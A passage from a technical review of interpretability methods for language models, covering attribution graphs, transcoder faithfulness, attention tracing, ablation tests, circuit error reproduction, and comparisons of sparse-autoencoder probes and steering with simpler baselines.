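The two figures almost certainly measure different things. Mao and colleagues build their graphs with error terms and frozen attention, but don't say whether they also used both in the agreement test. If they did, the two models should match exactly, apart from rounding. The calculations used 16-bit numbers, and rounding at that precision could easily swap two nearly tied tokens on two prompts out of 150.

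The size of the remaining difference supports the same conclusion. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 if they are identical. It was 0.0004 for Qwen3 0.6B and between 0.0012 and 0.0026 for the three larger Qwen3 models.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) measured the KL divergence for Llama-2-7B-chat with and without error nodes. It was 0.0014 on ten samples with them and 46.96 without them. A uniform distribution over Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give at most ln 32,000 ≈ 10.4, so the transcoders alone did far worse than a uniform guess. This isn't very surprising, because each transcoder had 4,096 features, no more than the number of entries in the model's residual vector.

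| Study | Agreement | Error terms | Attention | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 50% | No | Recomputed | Varied text, easy cases removed |
| Mao and colleagues | 98.7% | Probably | Probably frozen | Memory tasks in a fixed format |
| Wagle and colleagues | 99.2% | Yes | – | – |

Mao and colleagues found that in Qwen3 0.6B, ablating the ten main Manage features lowered the probability of the model's answer by 0.259 more than ablating random features did. For Write and Read, the difference was close to zero. They take the 98.7% to rule out poor transcoders as the reason, but it can't rule that out if the test included error terms.

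The 0.6B model also recalled 54% of the facts when it ran the full memory system, so some part of it extracts facts. That computation could be in the attention heads, in the error nodes, or spread over more than ten features. Mao and colleagues limit their claim to what they could detect in the MLPs.

Wagle and colleagues face a similar problem in their study of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each of four successful jailbreaks, they ablated the three features that had increased most, and none of these ablations made the model refuse. They suggest that the attacks act through many features at once. But so much of the computation is in error nodes that the ablations could equally have failed because the features represent too little of it.

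### Why the model attended where it did

The replacement and completeness scores don't count the missing attention computation. Each graph holds the attention patterns fixed, so the scores treat whatever a head copies as explained, even if nobody knows why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this made their graphs "essentially useless".

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not how it found the right word to copy.

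Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in this step. A head at position $q$ gives each earlier position $k$ a score, and the softmax of these scores gives the attention weights. Leaving aside normalisation and position, the score is

$$\text{score}(q,k) = \mathbf{x}_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for that head. An SAE writes each residual vector as a sum of features, a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

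$$a_i^{(q)}\, a_j^{(k)} \left(\mathbf{d}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \mathbf{d}_j\right)$$

For example, if one feature has an activation of 4, the other has an activation of 3, and the part in brackets is 0.25, the pair adds 3.0 to the score. The analyst sorts the terms by size and reads the largest ones. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, plus terms that involve the biases and errors.

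In the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles specifically. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention scores. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". They had to suppress the features in 3% to 10% of all heads, perhaps because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending to "Sally".

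Explaining a head's scores is only useful if the analyst knows which heads matter for a given edge. This is hard to work out between transcoder features that are many layers apart. In a model with 8 heads per layer, information can cross ten layers in 9^10 ways, or more than 3 billion, even before counting the positions it might pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer of heads. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

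$$a_s\, a_t \left(\mathbf{d}_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, \mathbf{d}_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $O_hV_h$ determines what the head copies and the last factor is its attention weight between the two positions. The price is that edges through the MLPs are approximate again, as in the circuits of Marks and colleagues.

Knowing which head carried an edge can explain the whole answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the graph showed fairly similar "banana" features leading to the answer. The difference was that one group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another group attends to it when the colour doesn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' input changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

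The method still leaves out some of the attention computation. It explains the score at each position, but attention weights also depend on the scores at other positions. If "Sally" has a score of 3.0 and every other word has a very low score, nearly all the attention goes to "Sally". If a second name also had a score of 3.0, "Sally" would get only about half the attention, even though its own score had not changed. Analysts have to look for these other high-scoring words by hand.

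Reconstruction error also limited what Kamath and colleagues could trace on a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. They found that attention heads attend to "correct answer" features at 1945, but they couldn't work out how the model had computed those features, because error nodes hid the inputs from other words.

### Attention on open models

The same arithmetic works on any open model with residual-stream SAEs. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, an informal LessWrong post, applies it to the heads in layer 13 of Gemma 2, using Gemma Scope features from layer 12. For Gemma and Qwen3, the arithmetic has to account for position because the query-key matrix changes with the distance between tokens.

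The OpenMOSS dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B instead use Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) modules, which replace each attention layer with many very simple heads, only a few of which are active on a token. Each head can be a node in the graph, so the analyst can see what it copied and which pairs of features made it attend where it did.

Replacing attention as well as MLPs adds a second imperfect stand-in to every layer. Kamath and colleagues tried two related designs, one that replaced attention layers and one that put SAEs on their outputs, and errors built up until error nodes dominated the graphs. Lorsa may do better, but comparing its replacement scores with those of MLP-only graphs would understate how much it explains, because the attention that an MLP-only graph leaves unexplained doesn't lower its score. A Lorsa graph could therefore score lower than an MLP-only graph of the same prompt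 and still explain more.

Researchers can also study attention heads without a dictionary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which a head compares positions into a few interpretable parts. A head scores a position highly when its key matches the query within one of these parts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool that shows how a head behaves across many texts. This is a useful check because Kamath and colleagues name each head after its role on one prompt and don't expect that to be its only role.

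### Features that stayed inactive

A graph normally includes only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being off. Ameisen and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the form of a question adds 5 to a "can't answer" feature and the name Michael Jordan subtracts 7. The total is −2, so the feature stays off and the model answers. The graph omits both the feature and the −7 edge that kept it off.

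An analyst who suspects that a particular feature was suppressed can add it to the graph by hand and compute its inputs. Finding the right feature among millions is harder. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair, including those inactive in the other. They also suggest ablating active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active. Either approach can miss features, so finding no suppressed feature doesn't show that there wasn't one.

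### Long prompts and missing layers

On long prompts, the limit on feature nodes can exclude most of the active features. For a 1,000-token prompt to Gemma 3 1B, with PLTs at an L0 of 10, the library's default limit keeps fewer than 3% of the active features. Mao and colleagues kept 4,096 feature nodes for prompts that can contain a whole conversation. Qwen3 0.6B has 28 layers, so even one active feature per layer and token would reach that number after 146 tokens.

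The omitted features have less estimated influence than the ones the software keeps, so the loss is smaller than these percentages suggest. When Ameisen and colleagues build large graphs step by step, they count features as errors until they have traced them. This rule also makes sense for scoring, because otherwise tracing fewer features could improve a graph's score.

Whole layers can also be missing, for example if a small group has trained PLTs for only some of them. Comparing the graph's output with the model's doesn't detect this when error terms are included, because the entire MLP output of a missing layer goes into its error nodes. A graph with transcoders for 6 of a model's 32 layers would still match the model's output exactly.

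An analyst's findings can depend on which layers are missing. In Qwen3 8B, Mao and colleagues found that Write and Read both depend on a group of features around layer 34 of 36. Ablating this group reduced the probability of the right answer about 47 times as much as ablating a random feature in the same layer. Someone who traced only early layers would miss the group and might conclude that Write and Read have little in common.

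### Coverage figures to report

Each of these figures is easy to misread without the conditions behind it:

| Figure | What to state with it |
|---|---|
| FVU of each dictionary | Layer, L0, kind of text, and token positions left out |
| Rise in loss with the reconstruction in place | The original loss, and whether the test replaced one layer or all of them |
| Replacement and completeness scores | Scores for the prompt itself before pruning, and whether untraced features count as errors |
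| Next-token agreement without error terms | Whether the model recomputed attention, how the analyst chose the prompts, and how confident the original model was |
| Share of active features in the graph | Prompt length and the limit on nodes |
| Layers and sites with a dictionary | The full list, and how the graph treats the others |
| Edges that depend on attention | Which heads carry them, and whether anyone has explained where those heads attend |
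| Inactive features | The contrasting prompts used to look for them, or a statement that nobody looked |

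## Testing whether the traced mechanism is the model's own

A graph could trace all of the influence on an output back to input tokens, with no error nodes, and still show steps that the model never takes. This can happen because, when two functions match an MLP's output equally well on the training text, training favours the sparser one, whether or not the MLP computes it.

SAEs carry less of this risk because they only redescribe activations (Olah, 2025, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*). The description may be awkward to work with, but it won't mislead anyone about what the activations contain.

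Having to match its MLP's output in a single nonlinear step limits how wrong a transcoder can be. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every operation, which probably makes them the same program. But he also built a small example in which matching every step isn't enough. He presents this work as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in all of it.

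### A transcoder that memorises

The model in this example outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two ReLUs per input:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly the right features, one for each input's positive values and one for its negative values.

Olah then made 5% of the training data identical copies of one input, $\mathbf{p} = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

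$$\mathbf{p}\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b)$$

This "datapoint feature" fires on $\mathbf{p}$ and outputs $\mathbf{p}$. Nothing in the model corresponds to it, because the model processes $\mathbf{p}$ like any other input. The ordinary features for the first three inputs also changed so that they no longer fired on $\mathbf{p}$.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty, since the true mechanism needs three active features on $\mathbf{p}$ and the datapoint feature needs only one. If $\mathbf{p}$ makes up 5% of the data, using the datapoint feature saves 0.1 active features per input on average. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the penalty strength, and found that their product determined whether datapoint features formed.

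Some invented weights show what goes wrong. Let the datapoint feature's activation be $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$. Let the ordinary feature for positive $x_1$ be $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$, and likewise for $x_2$ and $x_3$. For the first three inputs and outputs, this gives:

| Input | Model's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
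| (1, 0.9, 1) | (1, 0.9, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

If most inputs are zero, cases like the last two rows rarely occur in training, so these errors add very little to the transcoder's training loss. A graph for (1, 1, 1) would have no error nodes. It would show all three inputs activating one feature that produces all three outputs, whereas the model handles each input separately.

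Changing the input exposes the mistake, but ablating the datapoint feature doesn't. When the second input falls to 0.9, only the second output changes in the model, but all three change in the transcoder. Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution, (1, 1, 1), from the model's output, which falls to zero as the graph predicts. This would happen with any feature that writes in the direction of the output.

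### Comparing Jacobians

The Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so it covers every small test of this kind at once. At (1, 1, 1), with the invented weights, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{model}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Olah saw the same kind of difference in his trained transcoders. He also measured memorisation more directly, by checking whether a feature's output at $\mathbf{p}$ points along $\mathbf{p}$ as a whole more than along any single coordinate. An output of (1, 1, 1) scores √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73, and an output of (1, 0, 0) scores zero. Unlike comparing Jacobians, this measure requires knowing in advance which input the transcoder has memorised, and for a language model we rarely do.

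It also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the difference during training:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians, which is 6 in the example. Computing full Jacobians for a real MLP would take a huge amount of computation, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector and compares the results, which is equivalent on average. In the toy model, this penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three repeated inputs stayed slightly distorted.

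A transcoder can partly satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights and very negative biases, which barely activate but still change the Jacobian. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because if a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian will contain many small effects that are only by-products of superposition.

It is hard to say how common datapoint features are in transcoders for language models. They could form because ordinary text contains many exact repeats, such as software licences and website boilerplate. But language models memorise some of these passages themselves, and in those cases a datapoint feature would correctly reflect what the model does.

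### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips

A CLT can also be unfaithful by leaving out steps, replacing the model's multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that together behave the same. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small model that computes a logical function in a known way.

The usual sparsity penalty favors one feature that writes to several layers over separate features for each layer. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature's penalty depends on its activation and on the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes to four layers with a vector of length 1 each time, the joined vector has a length of √4 = 2. Four separate features that write to one layer each would have lengths that add up to 4. The penalty also flattens out at high values, which makes the increase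 from writing to extra layers even smaller. So if a model goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, a CLT could activate fewer features by using a single Dallas feature that writes "Texas" at one layer and "Austin" at a later one.

Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case in the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph built with PLTs contains a path of seven Copenhagen features leading to a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. In the CLT graph, Copenhagen features appear only in layer 1. As they acknowledge, the CLT graph is unfaithful if the reinforcement also happens in the model.

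Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B have both PLT and CLT dictionaries, so an analyst can trace the same prompt with each. When the PLT graph has an intermediate step that the CLT graph lacks, the analyst can't determine which is right from the graphs alone, but knows to test that step in the original model.

### Why matching the final output doesn't help

Another idea is to train all the transcoders together so that the replacement model makes the same predictions as the original. Lindsey and colleagues tried this end-to-end fine-tuning on GPT-2 small. It lowered the KL divergence between the two models' predictions but, to their surprise, did not raise the replacement score.

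They don't explain the result, but a likely reason is that KL divergence depends only on the final output, whereas the replacement score depends on the error at every layer. Suppose that two MLPs each add something to a logit (the numbers are invented):

| | First MLP | Second MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Transcoders before fine-tuning | 4.5 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
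| Transcoders after fine-tuning | 4.5 | 3.5 | 8.0 |

Fine-tuning makes the total exactly right, but it changes the error nodes from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.5 and −0.5. In absolute values, the share of the logit's input that comes from errors rises from 0.7/8.0 ≈ 9% to 1.0/9.0 ≈ 11%, so the replacement score gets slightly worse.

The second transcoder now makes up for the first one's error, which the second MLP never had to do. This kind of fine-tuning therefore weakens the requirement that transcoders match the model at every layer, which was the main reason to expect them to be faithful. An analyst should not take a low KL divergence as evidence that the transcoders follow the same steps as the model.

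### Making the same change in both models

The most direct test of faithfulness is to disturb the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compare the effects in later layers. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their 18-layer model by changing the residual stream at one token, keeping attention patterns frozen in both models, and subtracting the activations of an undisturbed run. This gives the actual change in the original model at each later layer and the change the replacement model predicts.

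One layer after the disturbance, the predicted and actual changes had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Even with the best scaling, a prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has a squared error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 times the squared length of the actual change. So the predictions seem to have been about the right size, with most of the error in their direction.

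The predictions got much worse over several layers. Their direction drifted gradually, but their size could be very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the normalisation factors are frozen, whereas in the original model they dampen any disturbance that makes the residual vector longer.

Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstruct activations better. Better coverage can therefore come with worse faithfulness, so it makes sense to measure them separately. PLTs and CLTs had similar cosine similarities. PLTs had lower squared error one layer later, but for the largest dictionaries their error grew somewhat faster after that. This test gives no sign that CLTs are less faithful overall, although an average over many disturbances could easily hide a few skipped steps.

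The result also depends on the type of disturbance. Ameisen and colleagues tried random directions, the patterns that activate features, and changes to earlier features, which they consider the most realistic. The model may hardly respond to a random direction, while the replacement model is most sensitive to the patterns that activate its own features.

They also compared graphs with ablations over 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first feature changed the second. That is fairly high, but some of the agreement may be automatic. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. With attention frozen, ablating A will almost certainly lower B, because the edge and the experiment use the same decoder direction, fixed route and encoder pattern, so only the effects on C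 and on the word can test the graph.

These results support using graphs to predict effects a few layers away. They give much weaker support to a chain of ten steps, and they don't cover effects that depend on a change in attention. They apply only to one model and its dictionaries, so anyone who uses a different model or set of dictionaries has to repeat the test.

### What a multiplier of −4 or 10 proves

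Most case studies don't compare the two models in this way. They change some features in the original model, often at unnatural strengths like the −4 and 10 in the Dallas experiment, and check whether its answer changes.

Suppose "Austin" leads the next most likely word by 2.0 logits, and a group of features contributes 0.5 of this. Setting the group to zero lowers the lead to 1.5 without changing the answer. If the effects are linear, multiplying the group by −4 lowers the lead by five times as much, or 2.5, so the other word becomes the answer. This change shows that the features can control the model's output, but they contributed only a quarter of the original lead.

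A multiplier of 10 adds nine times a feature's normal contribution. At that strength, the effects are probably no longer linear. Features in later layers that normally stay off may turn on, and the model may end up in a state that no real text produces.

Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative multipliers, or activations well above a feature's usual range, to change an answer. They suspect this is because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. In the acronym example, they found six features for "the next letter is D" but only one for "the next letter is A". Multiplying the single feature by −1 had little effect on the answer, but multiplying it by −5 had more.

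This explanation is reasonable, but a feature that plays only a small role would behave the same way. One way to tell the difference is to look for related features, add them to the group, and set the whole group to zero. If missing features were the problem, the group should need less extreme multipliers as it grows, until setting it to zero is enough.

It also helps to report several strengths, not just the one that worked. Multipliers between 0 and 1 show how much the features contributed to the original answer, while negative multipliers mainly show what the features can do. If a feature was inactive on the original prompt, the natural strength to use is its activation on the prompt it came from.

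The controls should be random features that change the residual stream by the same amount as the labelled group. Matching only the number of features may not be enough, because important features tend to be strongly active. If the labelled group changes the residual stream by a vector of length 30 and the random group by one of length 8, the comparison favours the labelled group. Analysts can scale up the random group's change to match, and repeat the test with many random groups. As with the random baselines for SAEs, a result is not evidence for a label if random features can produce it too.

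A group that works at natural strength and clearly outperforms these controls has a specific effect on the answer, but it could still misrepresent the mechanism. The datapoint feature in the toy example would pass these tests, because ablating it removes the whole output and ablating other features does not.

### Ablating features in groups

A feature can also fail these tests even if the mechanism it belongs to is real. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) looked for the CLT features behind two tasks in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads something like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary".

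When Chen and colleagues changed one feature at a time, most changes had no effect. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B, although thousands were active. The researchers attribute this to redundancy and to other features compensating for the change.

Some of the remaining features may also have no effect because of how the test works. The method compares each prompt with an altered version. If the test replaces a feature's value with its value on the altered prompt, any feature with the same value on both prompts will have no effect. So the result doesn't show that all the remaining features are redundant.

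Some of them clearly matter in combination. Chen and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked features and measured how far the resulting predictions on IOI were from the original model's. For Gemma 2 2B, doubling the number of features from 100 to 200 lowered the KL divergence only from 0.77 to 0.76 when they ranked features by individual effect, but from 0.74 to 0.52 when they ranked them by a gradient estimate. In the ranking by individual effect, the features with any effect had all been included already, so the rest were added more or less at random.

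They measure how two features interact by comparing what the pair restores with what each restores alone:

$$\text{Syn}(b, c) = M(\{b, c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\})$$

Here $M$ is how much of the original behaviour returns when only those features are restored. To use invented numbers, if two redundant features restore 0.5 each and 0.6 together, the score is 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.4. If two features restore 0.1 each but 0.5 together, the score is 0.3. In Llama 3.2 1B, a feature for words that start with J had a score of −0.375 with a feature for the name "Jacob", which suggests that they overlap. Its score with a more general feature for given names was 0.156, so those two seem to work together.

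As with split SAE features, the remedy is to ablate whole groups of features. Each group should include all the features that play a given role, not just those active on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

Ablating a group of features shows only that something in the group matters. Ablating enough features will break almost any behaviour, so the random control groups must be the same size as the group being tested. If ablating a single feature changes the model's answer only when all the other features are held at their original values, other features probably compensate for its loss when they are free to change.

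### Reproducing the model's mistakes

An account of how a model works should also explain its errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on circuits made of attention heads and the connections between components, without transcoders. A circuit here is a small part of the model that researchers run while holding the rest at uninformative values such as averages.

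GPT-2 small gave the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would therefore agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing a single mistake. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues measured agreement separately for prompts that the model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong:

| IOI circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when it is wrong |
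|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Found automatically with ACDC | 98.7% | 9.3% |
| ACDC, with errors given half of the total weight | 91.0% | 37.0% |

ACDC tests a model's connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect its output. The remaining circuit is meant to match the model's predictions, including the wrong ones, but it missed more than 90% of the model's errors. Giving errors more weight helped, but reduced agreement on the correct answers.

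The hand-built circuit scored 0.956 out of 1 on a standard measure of how much of the model's average preference for the right name it preserves. This shows that such an average gives little information about individual prompts.

Part of the gap arises because models tend to make mistakes when two answers have nearly equal logits, and then a small difference between model and circuit can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, the gap shrank for several circuits on multiple-choice science questions but remained in every IOI circuit they report. However, one circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced a larger share of the model's errors (69.4%) than of its correct answers (65.6%).

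To find out what the hand-built circuit was missing, they added 63 head and token-position pairs. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Agreement on errors reached at most 41.3% with random additions of the same kind, and 20.4% with the original circuit biased towards the wrong name.

The extended circuit reproduced 137 more errors than the original. In 107 of these, it gave the right name when the researchers replaced the information it took from the object in the sentence, such as "bone", with information from the word "snack". The object's influence helps explain why the model fails, but there is little reason to include it in a circuit built to explain correct answers, because the object has nothing to do with who receives it.

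Zhang and colleagues call reproducing the model's errors a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit, because with only two possible names, a circuit can make the same mistake as the model for a different reason. In one of the ACDC experiments, shifting the output towards the wrong name reproduced at least as many errors as a more careful change to the values outside the circuit.

Attribution graphs need a different version of this test, because a local replacement model's error nodes make it match the original model exactly, including its mistakes. An analyst can instead use the graph to predict mistakes on new prompts. For example, if Gemma 2 2B finds the capital of a city's state by first identifying the state, it should do worst on cities that only weakly activate the features for their state. When it activates the wrong state's features, it should usually name that state's capital.

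### Graphs as hypotheses

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs offer "circuit hypotheses", which researchers can test and refine with interventions or other targeted methods, and Ameisen and colleagues agree. Defenders of the graphs don't usually claim that they are faithful in every detail. If a graph is wrong about a step, the experiment should fail, and the researcher loses some time but doesn't reach a false conclusion.

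This is a good reply when the claim is specific and other explanations predict a different result. In their study of planning in Qwen3, for instance, Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature directly promoted "an" and found that it mostly did not. An experiment on the original model can support a conclusion like this even if other parts of the graph are wrong.

The reply is weaker when the hypothesis and the test use the same dictionary. Ablating the toy datapoint feature seems to confirm a mechanism that doesn't exist, because the ablation uses the direction the transcoder learned. A more independent test would change the prompt, or copy the residual stream at one token from another prompt, and check whether later features respond as the graph predicts.

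It also doesn't help with claims that a model does *not* do something. Researchers can test only the hypotheses they have, and those won't include a step missing from the graph. If a CLT leaves out the Texas step, every experiment on the remaining features could succeed, and the analyst might still wrongly conclude that the model had memorised that Austin goes with Dallas.

A few experiments also can't confirm every edge in a graph. Ameisen and colleagues call their own validation "very coarse", because they usually change several features at once and check only whether the effects go in the expected direction. Ideally, they say, a graph would accurately predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

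Some flaws in a graph need less testing than this. Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity. A transcoder that uses ten separate features for ten points on a circle may describe a real mechanism clumsily, which makes the model harder to understand but doesn't necessarily lead to false predictions. A datapoint feature does lead to false predictions on inputs unlike the training data. Olah worries more about this second failure, because people could still learn true things from a faithful but clumsy dictionary.

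## Comparing these tools with simpler methods

A dictionary that passes all of these tests may still not be worth using, because a simpler method may do the same job. A linear probe can detect a concept, a prompt can steer a model, and the model's own neurons can be the nodes of a circuit.

### Detecting a known concept

A linear probe trained on only twenty labelled examples can easily fit noise, because an activation vector has thousands of entries. If an SAE has split the vector into meaningful features, the probe only has to pick out the few that are relevant to its task. SAE features should therefore help most when data are scarce or unreliable.

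*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with standard classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or a tweet is happy. The activations came from the last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The alternatives were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

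With so many SAEs to choose from, one of them will beat the baseline on any given test by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method for each task on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked the SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it slightly lowered the average test score. Adding SAE probes also didn't improve the average with as few as two examples or with very unequal classes. An SAE probe did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison with up to half of the training labels flipped.

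SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. (The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations its AUC was 0.64, because the feature doesn't fire on the French phrase.

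An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce one. Their last-token SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, but the baselines still used only the last token. When they added a baseline that also used the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

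Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025 on a task closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes did very well, even on kinds of request missing from the training data, while sparse probes on SAE features did clearly worse on those. The team then cut back its basic research on SAEs, but still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. These decisions are largely compatible, because the team could name harmful intent and collect examples of it, while a public suite also lets people look for things that nobody has named yet.

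### Steering a model

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the main comparison of steering methods. Its 500 concepts come from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, so each concept should have had its own feature. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote examples that contain it, and Gemma's ordinary replies served as examples without it, making 144 in total. At less than $0.00006 per example, this costs under a cent per concept, which weakens the argument that SAEs save people the trouble of labelling data.

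Each method then had to make the chat version of Gemma 2 2B or 9B work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero. A method therefore can't score well by forcing in the concept at the expense of everything else. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect the concepts. The detection scores below are AUCs averaged over both models, and the steering scores are averages over two layers of each model:

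| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model to rate the text, or tells Gemma to include the concept | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights (20 concepts only) | – | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
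| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both jobs | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE, by label | Uses the feature with that label | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE, by examples | Uses the feature that best separates the examples | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | Trains a direction to separate the examples | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
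| Word counts | Ignores the model's activations | 0.91 | – | – |

Choosing features by example instead of by label raised the SAE's detection score from 0.70 to 0.92, so many of the labels must have been poor. Wu and colleagues agree that automatic labels are part of the problem, because they tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. But 0.92 is also about what a classifier gets by counting words. (The word counts may owe some of their success to quirks in machine-written examples.)

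Better detection didn't lead to better steering. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, and using examples to choose SAE features left the features' steering scores about the same.

### Better features for steering

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains part of this failure by distinguishing input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. Strongly amplifying a layer 8 feature that responds to the word "primary" made the model write "school" over and over, as if "primary" had been the previous word. Amplifying a "hair" feature in layer 22 by a suitable amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Few features scored highly as both input and output features. Input features were mostly in the first half of the model,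 and output features in the last third.

An output score identifies useful features with a single run of the model. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that produces logits gives the words the feature should promote. The score measures whether amplifying the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," makes any of those words likely.

On AxBench with Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues kept only SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 and got steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs, and 0.602 and 0.580 for LoRA. Arad and colleagues describe their result as a two- to threefold improvement for SAEs, but their scores before filtering were already 0.293 and 0.387. Filtering therefore multiplied the scores by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, and the rest of the improvement must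 come from other differences in the set-up.

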